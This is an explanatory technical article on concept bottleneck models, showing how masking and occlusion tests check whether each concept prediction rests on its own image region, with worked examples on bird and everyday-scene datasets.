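# Concept masking and occlusion tests: does each concept prediction depend on its own evidence?

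## Concept predictions and the evidence they should rest on

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts concepts and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. Concepts are named, human-understandable attributes of an input, such as "white tail" or "has bowl". Systems for recognising faces and animals used the idea as early as 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to modern neural networks and came close to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Its best bottleneck model misclassified about 20% of the birds in a test set of 200 species, compared with 17.5% for a comparable network without concepts.

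Such a model is attractive because a person can read its concepts and correct them. This works as intended only if the "white tail" prediction depends on the tail. A masking test checks this by hiding the tail and recording which concept predictions change.

### From photograph to label

Given a photograph of a black bird, the first part of the model, the concept predictor, turns the pixels into a concept score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The scores might be 0.97 for "black wing", 0.95 for "black beak", 0.90 for "medium size" and 0.08 for "large size". The second part, the label predictor, receives only these scores and outputs "crow". If g is the concept predictor, f is the label predictor and x is the image, the whole model is f(g(x)).

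Someone who doubts the label can inspect the scores. If she sees that the bird is large, she can swap the two size scores and rerun the label predictor, which may then output "raven". This operation is called an intervention, and *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) explains it with this pair of birds. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Their model for knee X-rays graded arthritis from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, the gain became large only after they had corrected several groups of concepts.

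They also compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept predictor. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise a weighted sum of concept error and label error, so label error also affects the concept scores.

A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It weights them by the concept score p and passes the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ to the label predictor. A correction sets p to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only c⁺ or c⁻, but either vector can still hold much more information about the image than a yes or a no.

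### Concept regions and locality

People who read a concept score tend to assume that it has the same basis as their own judgement. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, describe a radiologist using a model that outputs a score for "fracture". She may assume that the score comes from the pixels of the broken bone, and may then miss something in the image or give weight to something irrelevant. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a concept score comes from the relevant pixels, because the model receives images, concept labels and task labels but no information about which pixels go with which concept.

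*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that makes the assumption testable. The concept region (the paper's term is "local region") of a concept in a given image is a minimal set of input features that suffices to tell whether the concept holds. In a photograph of a fruit bowl, the region for "has apple" is the patch of pixels that shows the apple. Each concept has its own region, and its location varies from image to image. A concept score has locality if it depends only on its concept region, so that changing any pixels outside the region while keeping those inside the same does not change the score.

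Locality requires only that a concept score not depend on pixels outside the concept's region. A broken predictor that outputs 0.1 for every photograph satisfies this requirement, since its score depends on no pixels at all. A useful concept score must also respond when its own region changes, so a masking test has to measure the effect of masking both inside and outside that region.

Global concepts satisfy locality trivially. Judging from a photograph whether a bird is medium-sized or large, for example, may require seeing the entire bird and something beside it for scale. If a concept's region is the whole image, every possible predictor has locality, because there are no pixels outside the region that could change the score. Raman and colleagues leave such concepts aside for this reason. The definition is also hard to apply to absent concepts, because confirming that a picture contains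 no bowl requires checking everywhere a bowl could be, whereas one patch is enough to confirm that it contains one.

### Why high accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, every species with a white belly also has a white tail, and every species with a dark belly has a dark tail. A model trained on the collection could compute its "white tail" score entirely from belly pixels. The score would be right on every training image and on test images from the same collection. A bird with a white belly and a black tail would reveal the problem, but the test set has no such bird. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned spurious correlations. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) likewise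 argues that accurate concepts need not have the meaning people give them, and in its experiments concept accuracy was not closely related to other measures of concept quality.

The model gives the odd bird a high score for "white tail" because of its white belly, without using the tail at all. A person sees that the tail is black and sets the score to 0. If the label predictor learned from the model's own scores, it has only seen low "white tail" scores with dark bellies, so the correction pushes the label towards dark-bellied species even though this bird's belly is white. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a "curved beak" score that actually tracks the species as a whole.

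The argument is about mechanism, and they did not measure interventions themselves. It is also weaker for independent training, where the label predictor has learned from labels for the tail, so a corrected value means roughly what the person intends. Koh and colleagues found that corrections worked better in independently trained models, but they suspected that for the bird models part of the difference arose because they had to edit the raw scores of the other two kinds in a makeshift way. Inspection misleads under any of these schemes, because a person who reads 0.95 for "white tail" will believe that the tail was the evidence.

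### Locality, leakage and spurious correlation

Discussions of concept models often run these terms together, and a model can have any one of the problems without the others.

A concept's score or embedding leaks if it carries information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the concept means. Debole and colleagues give the example of a classifier of celebrity photographs whose "young" score also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps to predict "male". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates leakage by comparing errors on the knee X-rays. Jointly trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models could not have had lower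 errors if their one number had held only the concept.

That comparison works the same wherever in the X-ray the extra information came from. Locality is about exactly this "where". A "white tail" score computed from tail pixels alone has locality, yet if it runs slightly higher for forked tails than for rounded ones, it leaks tail shape to the label predictor. (One of the measures that Raman and colleagues propose has the name "locality leakage". It records how far changes outside the concept region can push a score, and has little to do with leakage in the present sense.)

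A spurious correlation, by contrast, is a property of the data: two things occur together in the training set but may not elsewhere. A model that relies on the correlation may therefore fail on new data. Koh and colleagues tested for this by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and they shuffled the pairing at test time. The ordinary network then misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. They attribute the advantage to many species sharing each concept, so that it appears against many backgrounds and is only weakly correlated with any one of them. The bottleneck models' concept error was still about 0.07, roughly twice that on ordinary photographs, although the pasted pictures may account for some of the increase.

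A concept predictor uses a proxy cue when it relies on evidence outside the concept region that happens to accompany the concept in training, as in the belly example. In that case, a spurious correlation has caused a failure of locality. A spurious correlation can also lie inside the region. If all the red fruit in a training set is shiny, a "red fruit" score may depend on the shine while using only evidence from the fruit. Locality can also fail when the data contain no correlation to exploit. Raman and colleagues generated images with a square or a triangle at each of several positions, choosing the shapes independently so that one position gave no information about another. The concept predictors reached perfect accuracy, but deliberately chosen changes outside a concept's region could still shift its score by 0.4 or more on average.

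Whether a concept score should draw on context depends on what the score is for. An experienced birder who sees only a bird's head will often know the colour of its tail, and this inference is perfectly good as a best guess about a tail that nobody can see. The same inference is wrong as a statement of what in the picture supports the label, even when the guess is right. Raman and colleagues object to the use of context because the score then reflects a correlation rather than the presence of the concept, and becomes fragile when the surroundings change. Saralajew and colleagues are more tolerant of leakage, accepting that some may be necessary for an accurate model when the list of concepts is too short to determine the label.

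### The birds and the everyday scenes

Most of the evidence on real photographs comes from two public datasets. The first is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. According to Caltech, it has 11,788 images of 200 species, and each image has 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 part locations and one box around the bird. Research on concept models normally uses the version processed by Koh and colleagues, which keeps 112 of the attributes, in 28 groups such as wing colour or beak shape. Each part location is a keypoint, a single point marking a part such as the beak or tail, with a flag for whether the part is visible. Keypoints don't show a part's outline, so anyone who wants to hide a tail must decide how much of the picture around the point to cover.

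COCO (Common Objects in Context) consists of images of everyday scenes. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types. Crowd workers traced the outline of each object. The COCO website lists 80 object categories and 1.5 million objects. In work on concept models, each concept is the presence of an object ("has bowl", "has spoon"), and the object's bounding box, the rectangle around it, serves as the concept region. Raman and colleagues use ten of the objects and define the label as whether any object from a fixed subset is present.

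The box is an approximation too. Lin and colleagues wanted images that showed objects together rather than alone, so they collected amateur photographs from Flickr by searching for pairs such as "dog + car". Their images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average. They point out that some objects are so small or ambiguous that only the context reveals what they are. The pixels in the box are not enough to identify such an object, so its concept region, strictly defined, is larger than the box.

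### Labels for a class and labels for an image

The two datasets also differ in what their concept labels describe. Class-level labels describe a category, and every image in the category gets the same labels. Per-image labels, which many papers call instance-level, describe a single image. Furby and colleagues explain the difference with playing cards. If each image shows one card and the class is "Two of Hearts", the concepts "Two" and "Hearts" are true of every image in the class, so class-level labels lose no information. If each image shows a poker hand and the class is "Three of a Kind", many different hands belong to the class, so only per-image labels can record which cards each image shows.

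COCO has per-image labels. CUB also began with them, but each image was labelled by one crowd worker with no expertise in birds, and one worker would call a belly "red" where another called it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow images had the label "black wings", all crows received it. They then dropped every attribute found in fewer than ten species, which left 112 attributes.

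The vote removes much of the noise but introduces a different error. A photograph that shows only a bird's head still gets the species' label for tail colour, and a female gets the male's labels if males are in the majority. Saralajew and colleagues found that class-level and per-image labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They also note that a model that recognises the species can infer all 112 concept labels from it and score 100% on concept accuracy without using the evidence for any of them. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had a concept error of about 3% on these labels. Part of that accuracy reflects the imbalance in the labels, since absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one and a constant answer of "absent" would be right some 90% of the time. Concept accuracy on class-level labels can't be used to determine how much of the rest comes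 from beaks, wings and tails and how much from recognising the species.

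## How a masking test is run and how its results are read

Occlusion tests are older than concept bottleneck models. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". For a photograph of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the lettering on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. A strong internal response to a region is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on that region, and covering the region is a more direct check.

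They also hid the same part (the left eye, the right eye or the nose) in five photographs of dogs facing the camera, and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed from dog to dog. They then hid random parts of the dogs to get a baseline for judging whether those scores were low. On a scale where lower means more consistent, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079 in the network's fifth layer, and the random parts scored 0.107. The difference almost vanished in the seventh layer.

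The simplest masking test of a concept model hides one part of the object in one picture. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed the head from a photograph of a bird, and the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell from 86.4% to 82.7%, even though no forehead was left in the picture. This result comes from one image, and it doesn't show how much the probability would have changed if they had removed a wing instead. A full test repeats the operation over many images, concepts and masks.

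### From one mask to a masking matrix

The first step is to locate each concept's region. On COCO, this is the object's box. On CUB, Raman and colleagues cover every pixel within 0.3 image widths of the part's keypoint, except pixels closer to the centre of another concept. Saralajew and colleagues map concepts to parts. "Belly colour" maps to the belly point, and "head pattern" maps to the crown, forehead and nape together. They exclude size, overall shape and primary colour because these have no particular place on the bird.

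Some datasets have no such annotations. *Hide and Seek* (2026) finds a concept's patches with SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, and discards pictures in which the mask is poor, for instance because it hides the whole image. The method measures the effect on the class label rather than on concept scores, but the same way of placing masks would work for both.

The mask has to cover every instance of the concept. In a photograph with two bowls, hiding one leaves the other as evidence for "has bowl", and the same is true of a bird with both wings visible. A mask that misses its target gives the same result as a predictor that doesn't use the target, so it helps to check a sample of masked pictures before looking at any scores.

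The next step is to choose what replaces the masked part of the image. Raman and colleagues use black and repeat the test with the average colour of the training images, while Saralajew and colleagues blur the part. The fill and the size of the mask can change a prediction by themselves, which is one reason to use control masks.

The tester then runs the model on the original image and records every concept score. Next, the tester hides one concept's region, runs the model again, and records every score again, including those of concepts still in full view. The tester repeats this for each of the other concepts, and then for control masks of similar size over random or unrelated places. The model does not need retraining. Each image takes one run on the original, up to 15 with part masks, and as many with random masks, so the 5,794 test images of CUB take at most about 180,000 runs.

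The results go into a masking matrix, whose rows are predicted concepts and whose columns are masked concepts. Each cell holds the average change in the row's prediction when the column's concept is masked. If each prediction depends on its own concept's region and on no other masked region, the diagonal values are large and the rest are near zero. Raman and colleagues draw such a matrix for bird parts.

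The "tail" column records how all the predictions change when the tail is hidden. The "tail" row records how the tail prediction changes when the tail, the belly, the wing and other parts are masked in turn. The row is needed to tell whether the tail score has locality. A single tail mask that lowers the tail prediction and leaves the others unchanged doesn't show that the tail prediction uses only the tail, because masking the belly might change it too.

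A spoon often lies in a bowl, so a box that masks the bowl may hide the spoon too. A drop in the "has spoon" prediction is then not an error. Raman and colleagues exclude such overlapping pairs image by image, counting a mask as irrelevant to a concept only if the mask and the concept's region share no pixels.

Overlap also arises because some bird concepts describe the same or overlapping body parts. Wing colour, wing pattern and wing shape all belong to the wing, so one mask covers all three. "Underparts" includes the belly and the breast. It makes sense to group the concepts for each part and to count a belly mask as a target mask for "underparts" too, or at least to leave the cell for that pair out of the off-diagonal average.

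### Scoring by the size of the change

Raman and colleagues condense the matrix into two numbers. Let x be an image, k the number of concepts and g(x)ⱼ the score of concept j. M(x, j) is a copy of x in which a constant value replaces every pixel in the region of concept j. The relevant-masking score of the image is

(1/k) · Σⱼ | g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ |

For each concept, this measure takes the absolute change in score when the concept's own region is hidden, then averages these changes over the k concepts.

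For the other number, let S(x, j) be the set of concepts whose regions in x do not overlap the region of j, and |S(x, j)| the number of concepts in that set. The irrelevant-masking score is

(1/k) · Σⱼ (1/|S(x, j)|) · Σⱼ′ | g(M(x, j′))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ |

where j′ runs over S(x, j). The prediction is still for concept j, but the mask now covers some other concept j′. The inner sum averages over all the masks that ought not to matter, and the outer sum averages over concepts. If a concept overlaps with every other concept in the image, S(x, j) is empty and the term is undefined, so the tester has to skip it.

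In an invented example, a photograph shows an apple, a jug and a spoon, well apart. The "has apple" score is 0.95. It drops to 0.15 with the apple hidden, to 0.90 with the jug hidden and to 0.93 with the spoon hidden. The apple's contribution to relevant masking is the 0.80 drop when it is hidden. Its contribution to irrelevant masking is 0.035, the average of the 0.05 and 0.02 drops when the jug and spoon are hidden. A good concept predictor has a high value for relevant masking and a low value for irrelevant masking.

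Taking the absolute value hides whether a mask raised or lowered the score. The occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on visual explanations of image classifiers, show this direction. Where the "tiger cat" score falls under the mask, the hidden pixels were evidence for the cat, and where it rises, they may have shown something the classifier confuses with the cat. Absolute changes also never cancel out when averaged. If a mask raises a score by 0.05 in half the images and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half, the signed average is 0 but the absolute average is 0.05. An unsteady predictor can therefore have a noticeable irrelevant-masking score even though masking doesn't consistently raise or lower its predictions.

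The relevant-masking score can also be low for a perfect predictor. Suppose that one bird in ten has a white tail, and that the predictor outputs 1 for those birds and 0 for the rest. With the tail hidden, it has no evidence and outputs 0.1, the frequency of white tails. Its output changes by 0.9 for the white-tailed bird and by 0.1 for each of the nine others, so the average change is 0.18. In general, the average change is 2p(1 − p) for a concept with frequency p, which is never more than 0.5. Since roughly nine in ten of the CUB labels are "absent", a relevant-masking score of, say, 0.15 on that dataset could come from a predictor that behaves almost ideally. The score is therefore more informative when compared with the irrelevant-masking score than on its own.

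Objects have a similar problem. A picture without a bowl has no bowl box to black out, so "has bowl" contributes a change of exactly zero if we apply the formula literally.

### Contrasts with control masks

Saralajew and colleagues avoid this dilution by scoring only concepts that are marked as present. They blur the part that belongs to the concept and record the target drop, meaning the score before minus the score after. They then do the same with a random mask and with a mask over an unrelated part. They describe two contrasts in words, which come to

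target minus random = drop under the target mask − drop under a random mask

target minus unrelated = drop under the target mask − drop under a mask over an unrelated part

Both should be clearly positive if a score rests on its own evidence. Results are averaged first within groups of concepts that share an anatomical location, then across groups, so that a part with many concepts does not dominate the overall result.

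A random mask may land on grass or sky, but a mask over an unrelated part always removes some of the bird, and with it some information about the species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring the tail lowers the "white tail" score by 0.30, blurring a random region lowers it by 0.10, and blurring the breast lowers it by 0.25. The contrast is 0.20 with the random control and 0.05 with the breast control. The score drops when part of the bird is hidden, but hardly more for the tail than for the breast. With only the random control, the same predictor would have looked fairly good.

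A contrast can be small because the target drop is small or because the control drop is large. These two cases call for different remedies, so the results should include both drops alongside the contrast.

Drops from different models may not be comparable. Saralajew and colleagues test one model whose concept scores are cosines between −1 and 1 and another whose scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. A drop of 0.4 is a fifth of the cosine range but two fifths of the probability range. The models also differ in how they crop the photographs and in which image–concept pairs enter the average. Saralajew and colleagues therefore advise comparing target and control masks within a model, not raw drops across models.

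*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses another scheme, for models that learn without human concept labels. It blacks out the box around a concept that is present and reports both the difference between the concept's scores before and after masking and the ratio of the new score to the old. These measures can disagree, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 both leave 67% of the score, but the first is three times as large. The test has no control mask, so it can't show how much of a drop comes from covering a patch of the image, regardless of what the patch contains. The results can still be used to rank models tested with the same boxes and the same fill.

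### A change in score is not a loss of accuracy

All these measures record how far a score moves, but the yes-or-no prediction changes only when the score crosses a threshold, usually 0.5. A "white tail" score can fall by 0.44, from 0.99 to 0.55, and the prediction is still "yes", while a fall of 0.02, from 0.51 to 0.49, changes it to "no".

Some papers misreport average absolute changes in score as changes in accuracy. Raman and colleagues describe a masking score of at most 0.15 as "only a 15% loss in accuracy", although their formula contains no labels and so cannot measure accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues make the same mistake about the same experiments when they say that masking changes the concept accuracy of two kinds of model by at most 3.5 points. Accuracy could have changed by more than these figures, by less or not at all.

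Probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide a large loss of evidence. Most concept predictors compute an unbounded raw score, z, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is nearly flat at both ends. If hiding the tail lowers the raw score from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. A drop half as large, from 1 to −1, lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. This matters most when comparing a confident model with a less confident one, because the confident model will seem less sensitive to every mask. Recording the raw scores along with the probabilities removes the ambiguity and requires no extra computation.

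Saturation also connects unrelated concepts. In a standard bottleneck model, a concept's raw score is the length of the image's feature vector, which all concepts share, times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Saralajew and colleagues found that images with longer feature vectors had more saturated concepts, with a correlation of 0.575. A mask that only shortens the feature vector could therefore pull many scores towards the middle at once, whichever part it covers. Every concept would then seem to depend on every part in the masking matrix.

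### The right answer once the evidence is gone

To score accuracy, one has to decide which prediction is correct for the masked image, and that depends on the kind of concept.

"Has bowl" describes what the picture shows, so covering the only bowl with a black rectangle changes the correct answer from "present" to "absent as far as can be seen", and the score should fall towards 0. The original label, however, is still "present". Suppose a predictor still outputs "bowl" for 80 of 100 pictures with the bowl masked. Its accuracy is 0.80 against the old labels and 0.20 against the new ones. A published accuracy for masked objects means little unless the author states which labels were used, because a high figure is a bad sign with the old labels and a good sign with the new ones.

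Masking a bird's white tail doesn't change the tail's colour, so the original label remains true, but the tail no longer provides evidence of its colour. The accuracy of a predictor that uses only the tail should therefore fall to the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, and its score should fall to the frequency of the concept. If 40% of the birds have white tails, the score should be about 0.40, which counts as "not white" and is right for 60% of the birds.

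Raman and colleagues expect instead that masking will make confident predictions uncertain, at around 50%. That target is right only for a concept present in about half the images. If one bird in ten has a white tail, a prediction of 50% for that concept after masking would be far too high.

Studies of uncertainty in concept models use a similar standard. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that in probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which estimate the uncertainty of each concept, uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of the picture. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compares several ways of training a concept model and finds that its own method often produces maximum uncertainty when the concept is fully blocked, while the others tend to leave the model confident that the concept is there.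 Uncertainty should rise when a tail is hidden, but when a bowl is hidden, the ideal prediction is closer to a confident "no bowl visible".

Class-level labels make the tail case harder to judge because they ignore what each photograph shows. A well-informed guess from the rest of the bird counts as correct in both training and testing. A correct answer after masking is therefore evidence about where the prediction came from, not a mistake about the bird.

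The base rate must be computed on the same images as the accuracy. If the test includes only birds with white tails, the base rate is 1.0 and accuracy can't fall towards it. A test that uses accuracy therefore needs images with and without the concept, and a test limited to images where the concept is present needs to use scores instead.

### Four outcomes of an invented test

The following numbers are made up. A model predicts "white tail", "black wing" and "hooked beak" for 1,000 photographs in which all three parts are visible and do not overlap. Four hundred of the birds have white tails, so the base rate for the tail concept is 0.60. Before masking, the model is right about the tail in 900 photographs, an accuracy of 0.90. The tester hides the tail in every photograph. The most the accuracy can fall, short of dropping below guessing, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The share of the possible drop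 that occurred is

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − base rate)

| Result of hiding the tail | Tail accuracy | Wing accuracy | Beak accuracy | Share of possible tail drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | – |
| Tail falls to the base rate, others hold | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Tail falls slightly, others hold | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Tail and wing both fall | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
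| Nothing moves | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.0 |

If tail accuracy falls to the base rate of 0.60 while wing and beak accuracy holds, the mask has removed only the information the model used to predict tails better than the base rate, as expected of a local predictor. The individual predictions are still worth checking, because a model that classifies a black mask as a black tail will predict "not white" every time and also score exactly 0.60. Repeating the test with another fill will usually distinguish the two explanations.

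If accuracy falls only to 0.87, and the tail is again the only concept to change, the model has kept 0.27 of its 0.30 advantage over guessing without seeing a tail. The rest of the picture must be enough for most of its correct answers. The model may still use the tail when it is visible, together with the belly, if either one is sufficient. The small drop may also not be specific to the tail. If a random mask of the same size lowers the accuracy to 0.88, only 0.01 of the fall remains to be explained, a net change of ten birds in a thousand.

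When the tail and wing predictions both fall, the most obvious explanation is that the wing prediction draws on the tail. If the base rate for "black wing" is 0.55, the wing prediction has lost 0.18 of the 0.33 it could lose before reaching the base rate, or a little over half. The mask may instead have covered part of the wing, since a perched bird's folded wingtips often lie along its tail, or it may have disturbed the model in general. The beak prediction held, which is evidence against a general disturbance, and a random mask of the same size would test for one directly. The "wing" column of the matrix shows whether the dependence runs both ways.

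If no predictions change, the first check is whether the mask was in the right place. The second is whether the raw scores changed, since the score for "white tail" may have fallen from 0.99 to 0.60 in every photograph without changing any answer. If the raw scores have not changed either, the model did not need the tail for these predictions. Huang and colleagues' headless bird comes close to this case, with a fall of less than four percentage points. A single mask does not show why the model can manage without the part it describes, but hiding several parts at once can reveal evidence that single masks miss.

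The share puts concepts with very different base rates on one scale. A concept that is absent from 90% of images has a base rate of 0.90, so a predictor with an accuracy of 0.97 can lose only 0.07 before it does no better than always answering "absent". A fall of 0.06, though small, is 86% of that possible drop. The share is unstable when the starting accuracy is close to the base rate, because the denominator is near zero, and it is undefined when the two are equal. It can also exceed 1. If the masked model answered "white" for every bird, its accuracy would be 0.40 and the share 1.67, which would mean the mask was pushing the model toward wrong answers as well as removing evidence.

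### What the ideal pattern leaves open

In the ideal result, the matrix has large drops on the diagonal and none elsewhere, and control masks have no effect. Each concept prediction then needs its own region and is insensitive to every other region the tester masked.

A concept score that passes a masking test may still respond to the wrong property of the right region. Hiding a tail removes its colour, length, shape and pattern together, so a "white tail" score will collapse whether it measures colour or length. Distinguishing the two requires changing the colour while keeping the length. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates altered images of roughly this kind. Its method strengthens or suppresses one concept in an image generator's internal representation and compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. The strength of the change is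 hard to choose, because too strong a change also alters features that go along with the concept, and too weak a change is hardly visible.

The test also misses dependence on areas that nobody masked. A matrix built from bird parts has no column for water, branches or sky, so a "webbed feet" score could depend on both the feet and the lake and still produce a clean row. Random control masks cover some of the background, but only a patch at a time. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the whole background and measures the relative fall in concept accuracy. This tests dependence on the surroundings directly, but it doesn't test one bird part against another.

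A search over the entire picture, like the sliding square, doesn't require choosing candidate regions in advance. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) divides the image into a grid, blacks out one patch at a time and picks the patch whose removal lowers the concept score most. If the patch picked for "white tail" is on the belly or the water, the prediction may depend on the wrong evidence. The search always returns a patch, even when removing it barely changes the score, so the size of the drop must be reported along with the location. A one-patch search can also miss evidence that is spread over several patches if removing any single one has little effect.

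## Why a masked concept can still be predicted correctly

A residual prediction is a model's prediction for a concept after a mask has covered the concept's region. Suppose a tester hides the tail in a set of bird photographs and the model still gets "white tail" right for most of them. The model may be guessing, inferring the tail's colour from another concept, or recognising the species and predicting its usual tail. Part of the tail may also still be visible, or the mask's outline may reveal what is under it. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but each produces errors on different birds.

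### Telling the causes apart

If 60% of the birds have dark tails, a model that answers "not white" whenever the tail is masked is right 60% of the time and wrong on every white-tailed bird. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on birds with and without white tails, detects this because it is 0.5 for any constant answer, whatever the base rate. A value clearly above 0.5 means that the masked picture still contains information about the tail and that the model uses it.

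A model that infers tail colour from belly colour will get the tail wrong on birds where the two differ. Comparing a model's accuracy on those birds with its accuracy on birds whose belly and tail match, when the tail is masked, can therefore show whether it relies on the belly.

A model that recognises the species can correctly predict the colours of a species with a white belly and a black tail. It fails on individuals that differ from the rest of their species, such as a female in a species where most photographs show males. Finding these errors requires labels for each individual bird, because class-level labels give every member the species' usual tail.

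If the mask was too small, part of the tail is still visible, and the model can use it to predict correctly even for unusual birds. Accuracy should then drop once a larger mask covers the whole tail, and by more than when a mask elsewhere on the bird grows by the same amount. Raman and colleagues enlarged the masks for tail colour and tail shape from a radius of 1% of the image width to 30%, letting them spill over neighbouring parts. They looked only at predictions that had been at least 75% confident, and even large masks did not change these much, so leftover tail pixels probably don't explain them.

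The table gives the accuracy of "white tail" predictions for 1,000 invented photographs with masked tails. Of the birds, 400 have white tails, 900 have bellies that match their tails, and 50 have a tail colour that is unusual for their species. These 50 are spread evenly over the other groups. The larger mask covers the whole tail but leaves the belly and head visible.

| How the model answers | All birds | Balanced accuracy | Belly matches tail | Belly differs from tail | Bird differs from its species | All birds, larger mask |
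|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not white" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Copies the belly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recalls the species | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Sees the rest of the tail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Real models will mix these strategies, so the gaps will be smaller. The groups that matter most are the smallest. If belly and tail match in every photograph, the comparison requires editing pictures or hiding both parts together.

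### Predicting one concept from the others

Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about how accurate a concept prediction can be when it uses only other concepts. A dataset has k concepts, and a model already predicts m of them without error. Concept j is not among those m. The theorem is about rules of the form "if concept i has the value r, answer q for concept j", where i is one of the known concepts and r and q are each 0 (absent) or 1 (present). "If the belly is white, answer that the tail is white" is such a rule. Suppose that s different rules all meet two conditions:

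P(cⱼ = q | cᵢ = r) ≥ 1 − α

P(cᵢ = r) ≥ β

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the true values of the two concepts. The first condition means that a rule is wrong in at most a share α of the images to which it applies. The second means that each rule applies to at least a share β of all images. The theorem then states that some predictor of concept j uses only the known concepts and has an error rate of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

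The predictor constructed in the proof checks the s rules in a fixed order and, for each image, outputs the answer of the first rule that applies. If none applies, it outputs "absent".

Let pᵤ be the share of images to which rule u applies. Rule u is the first to apply with probability pᵤ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵤ₋₁). Over all the rules, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each rule is wrong at most a share α of the time, so mistaken rules contribute at most α to the error. The probability that no rule applies is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₛ), which is at most (1 − β)ˢ because every pᵤ is at least β. Even if "absent" is wrong for all of those images, they add at most (1 − β)ˢ to the error.

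With α = 0.05, β = 0.4 and s = 5, each rule is right at least 95% of the time and applies to at least 40% of the images. The chance that none of the five applies is at most 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. The bound on the error rate is therefore 0.05 + 0.078, or about 0.128, so a predictor that uses no evidence from the tail could still predict it correctly in at least 87% of the images.

The proof multiplies the probabilities that the separate rules do not apply, which is valid only if the known concepts are independent of one another. It also requires each rule to be as reliable on the images not covered by earlier rules as on the rest. The theorem omits both assumptions and can fail without them. Suppose that "white belly", "white breast" and three similar concepts always occur together and are present in 40% of the birds. White tails occur in 95% of those birds and in half of the others. All the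 stated conditions hold with the same α, β and s, but the five rules apply to exactly the same birds, so no predictor restricted to these concepts can have an error below 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32.

Concepts that describe neighbouring parts of a bird are rarely independent, so the formula should not be used to calculate error rates on CUB. The general idea still holds, because a single concept is enough if it is informative in both directions. Suppose a white belly goes with a white tail 95% of the time, and a dark belly goes with a dark tail 95% of the time. Exactly one of these rules applies to each bird, so the error is at most 0.05, without assuming independence.

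The bound also has to be compared with the base rate. For a concept present in one image out of ten, always answering "absent" gives an error of 0.10, which is lower than 0.128.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will produce it. A predictor that reads the tail's colour from the tail also exists, and it is usually more accurate. Only experiments can show which one a network learns.

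### What networks learn from correlated concepts

In an early study, *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a CUB photograph. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, the model remained confident in two of these predictions.

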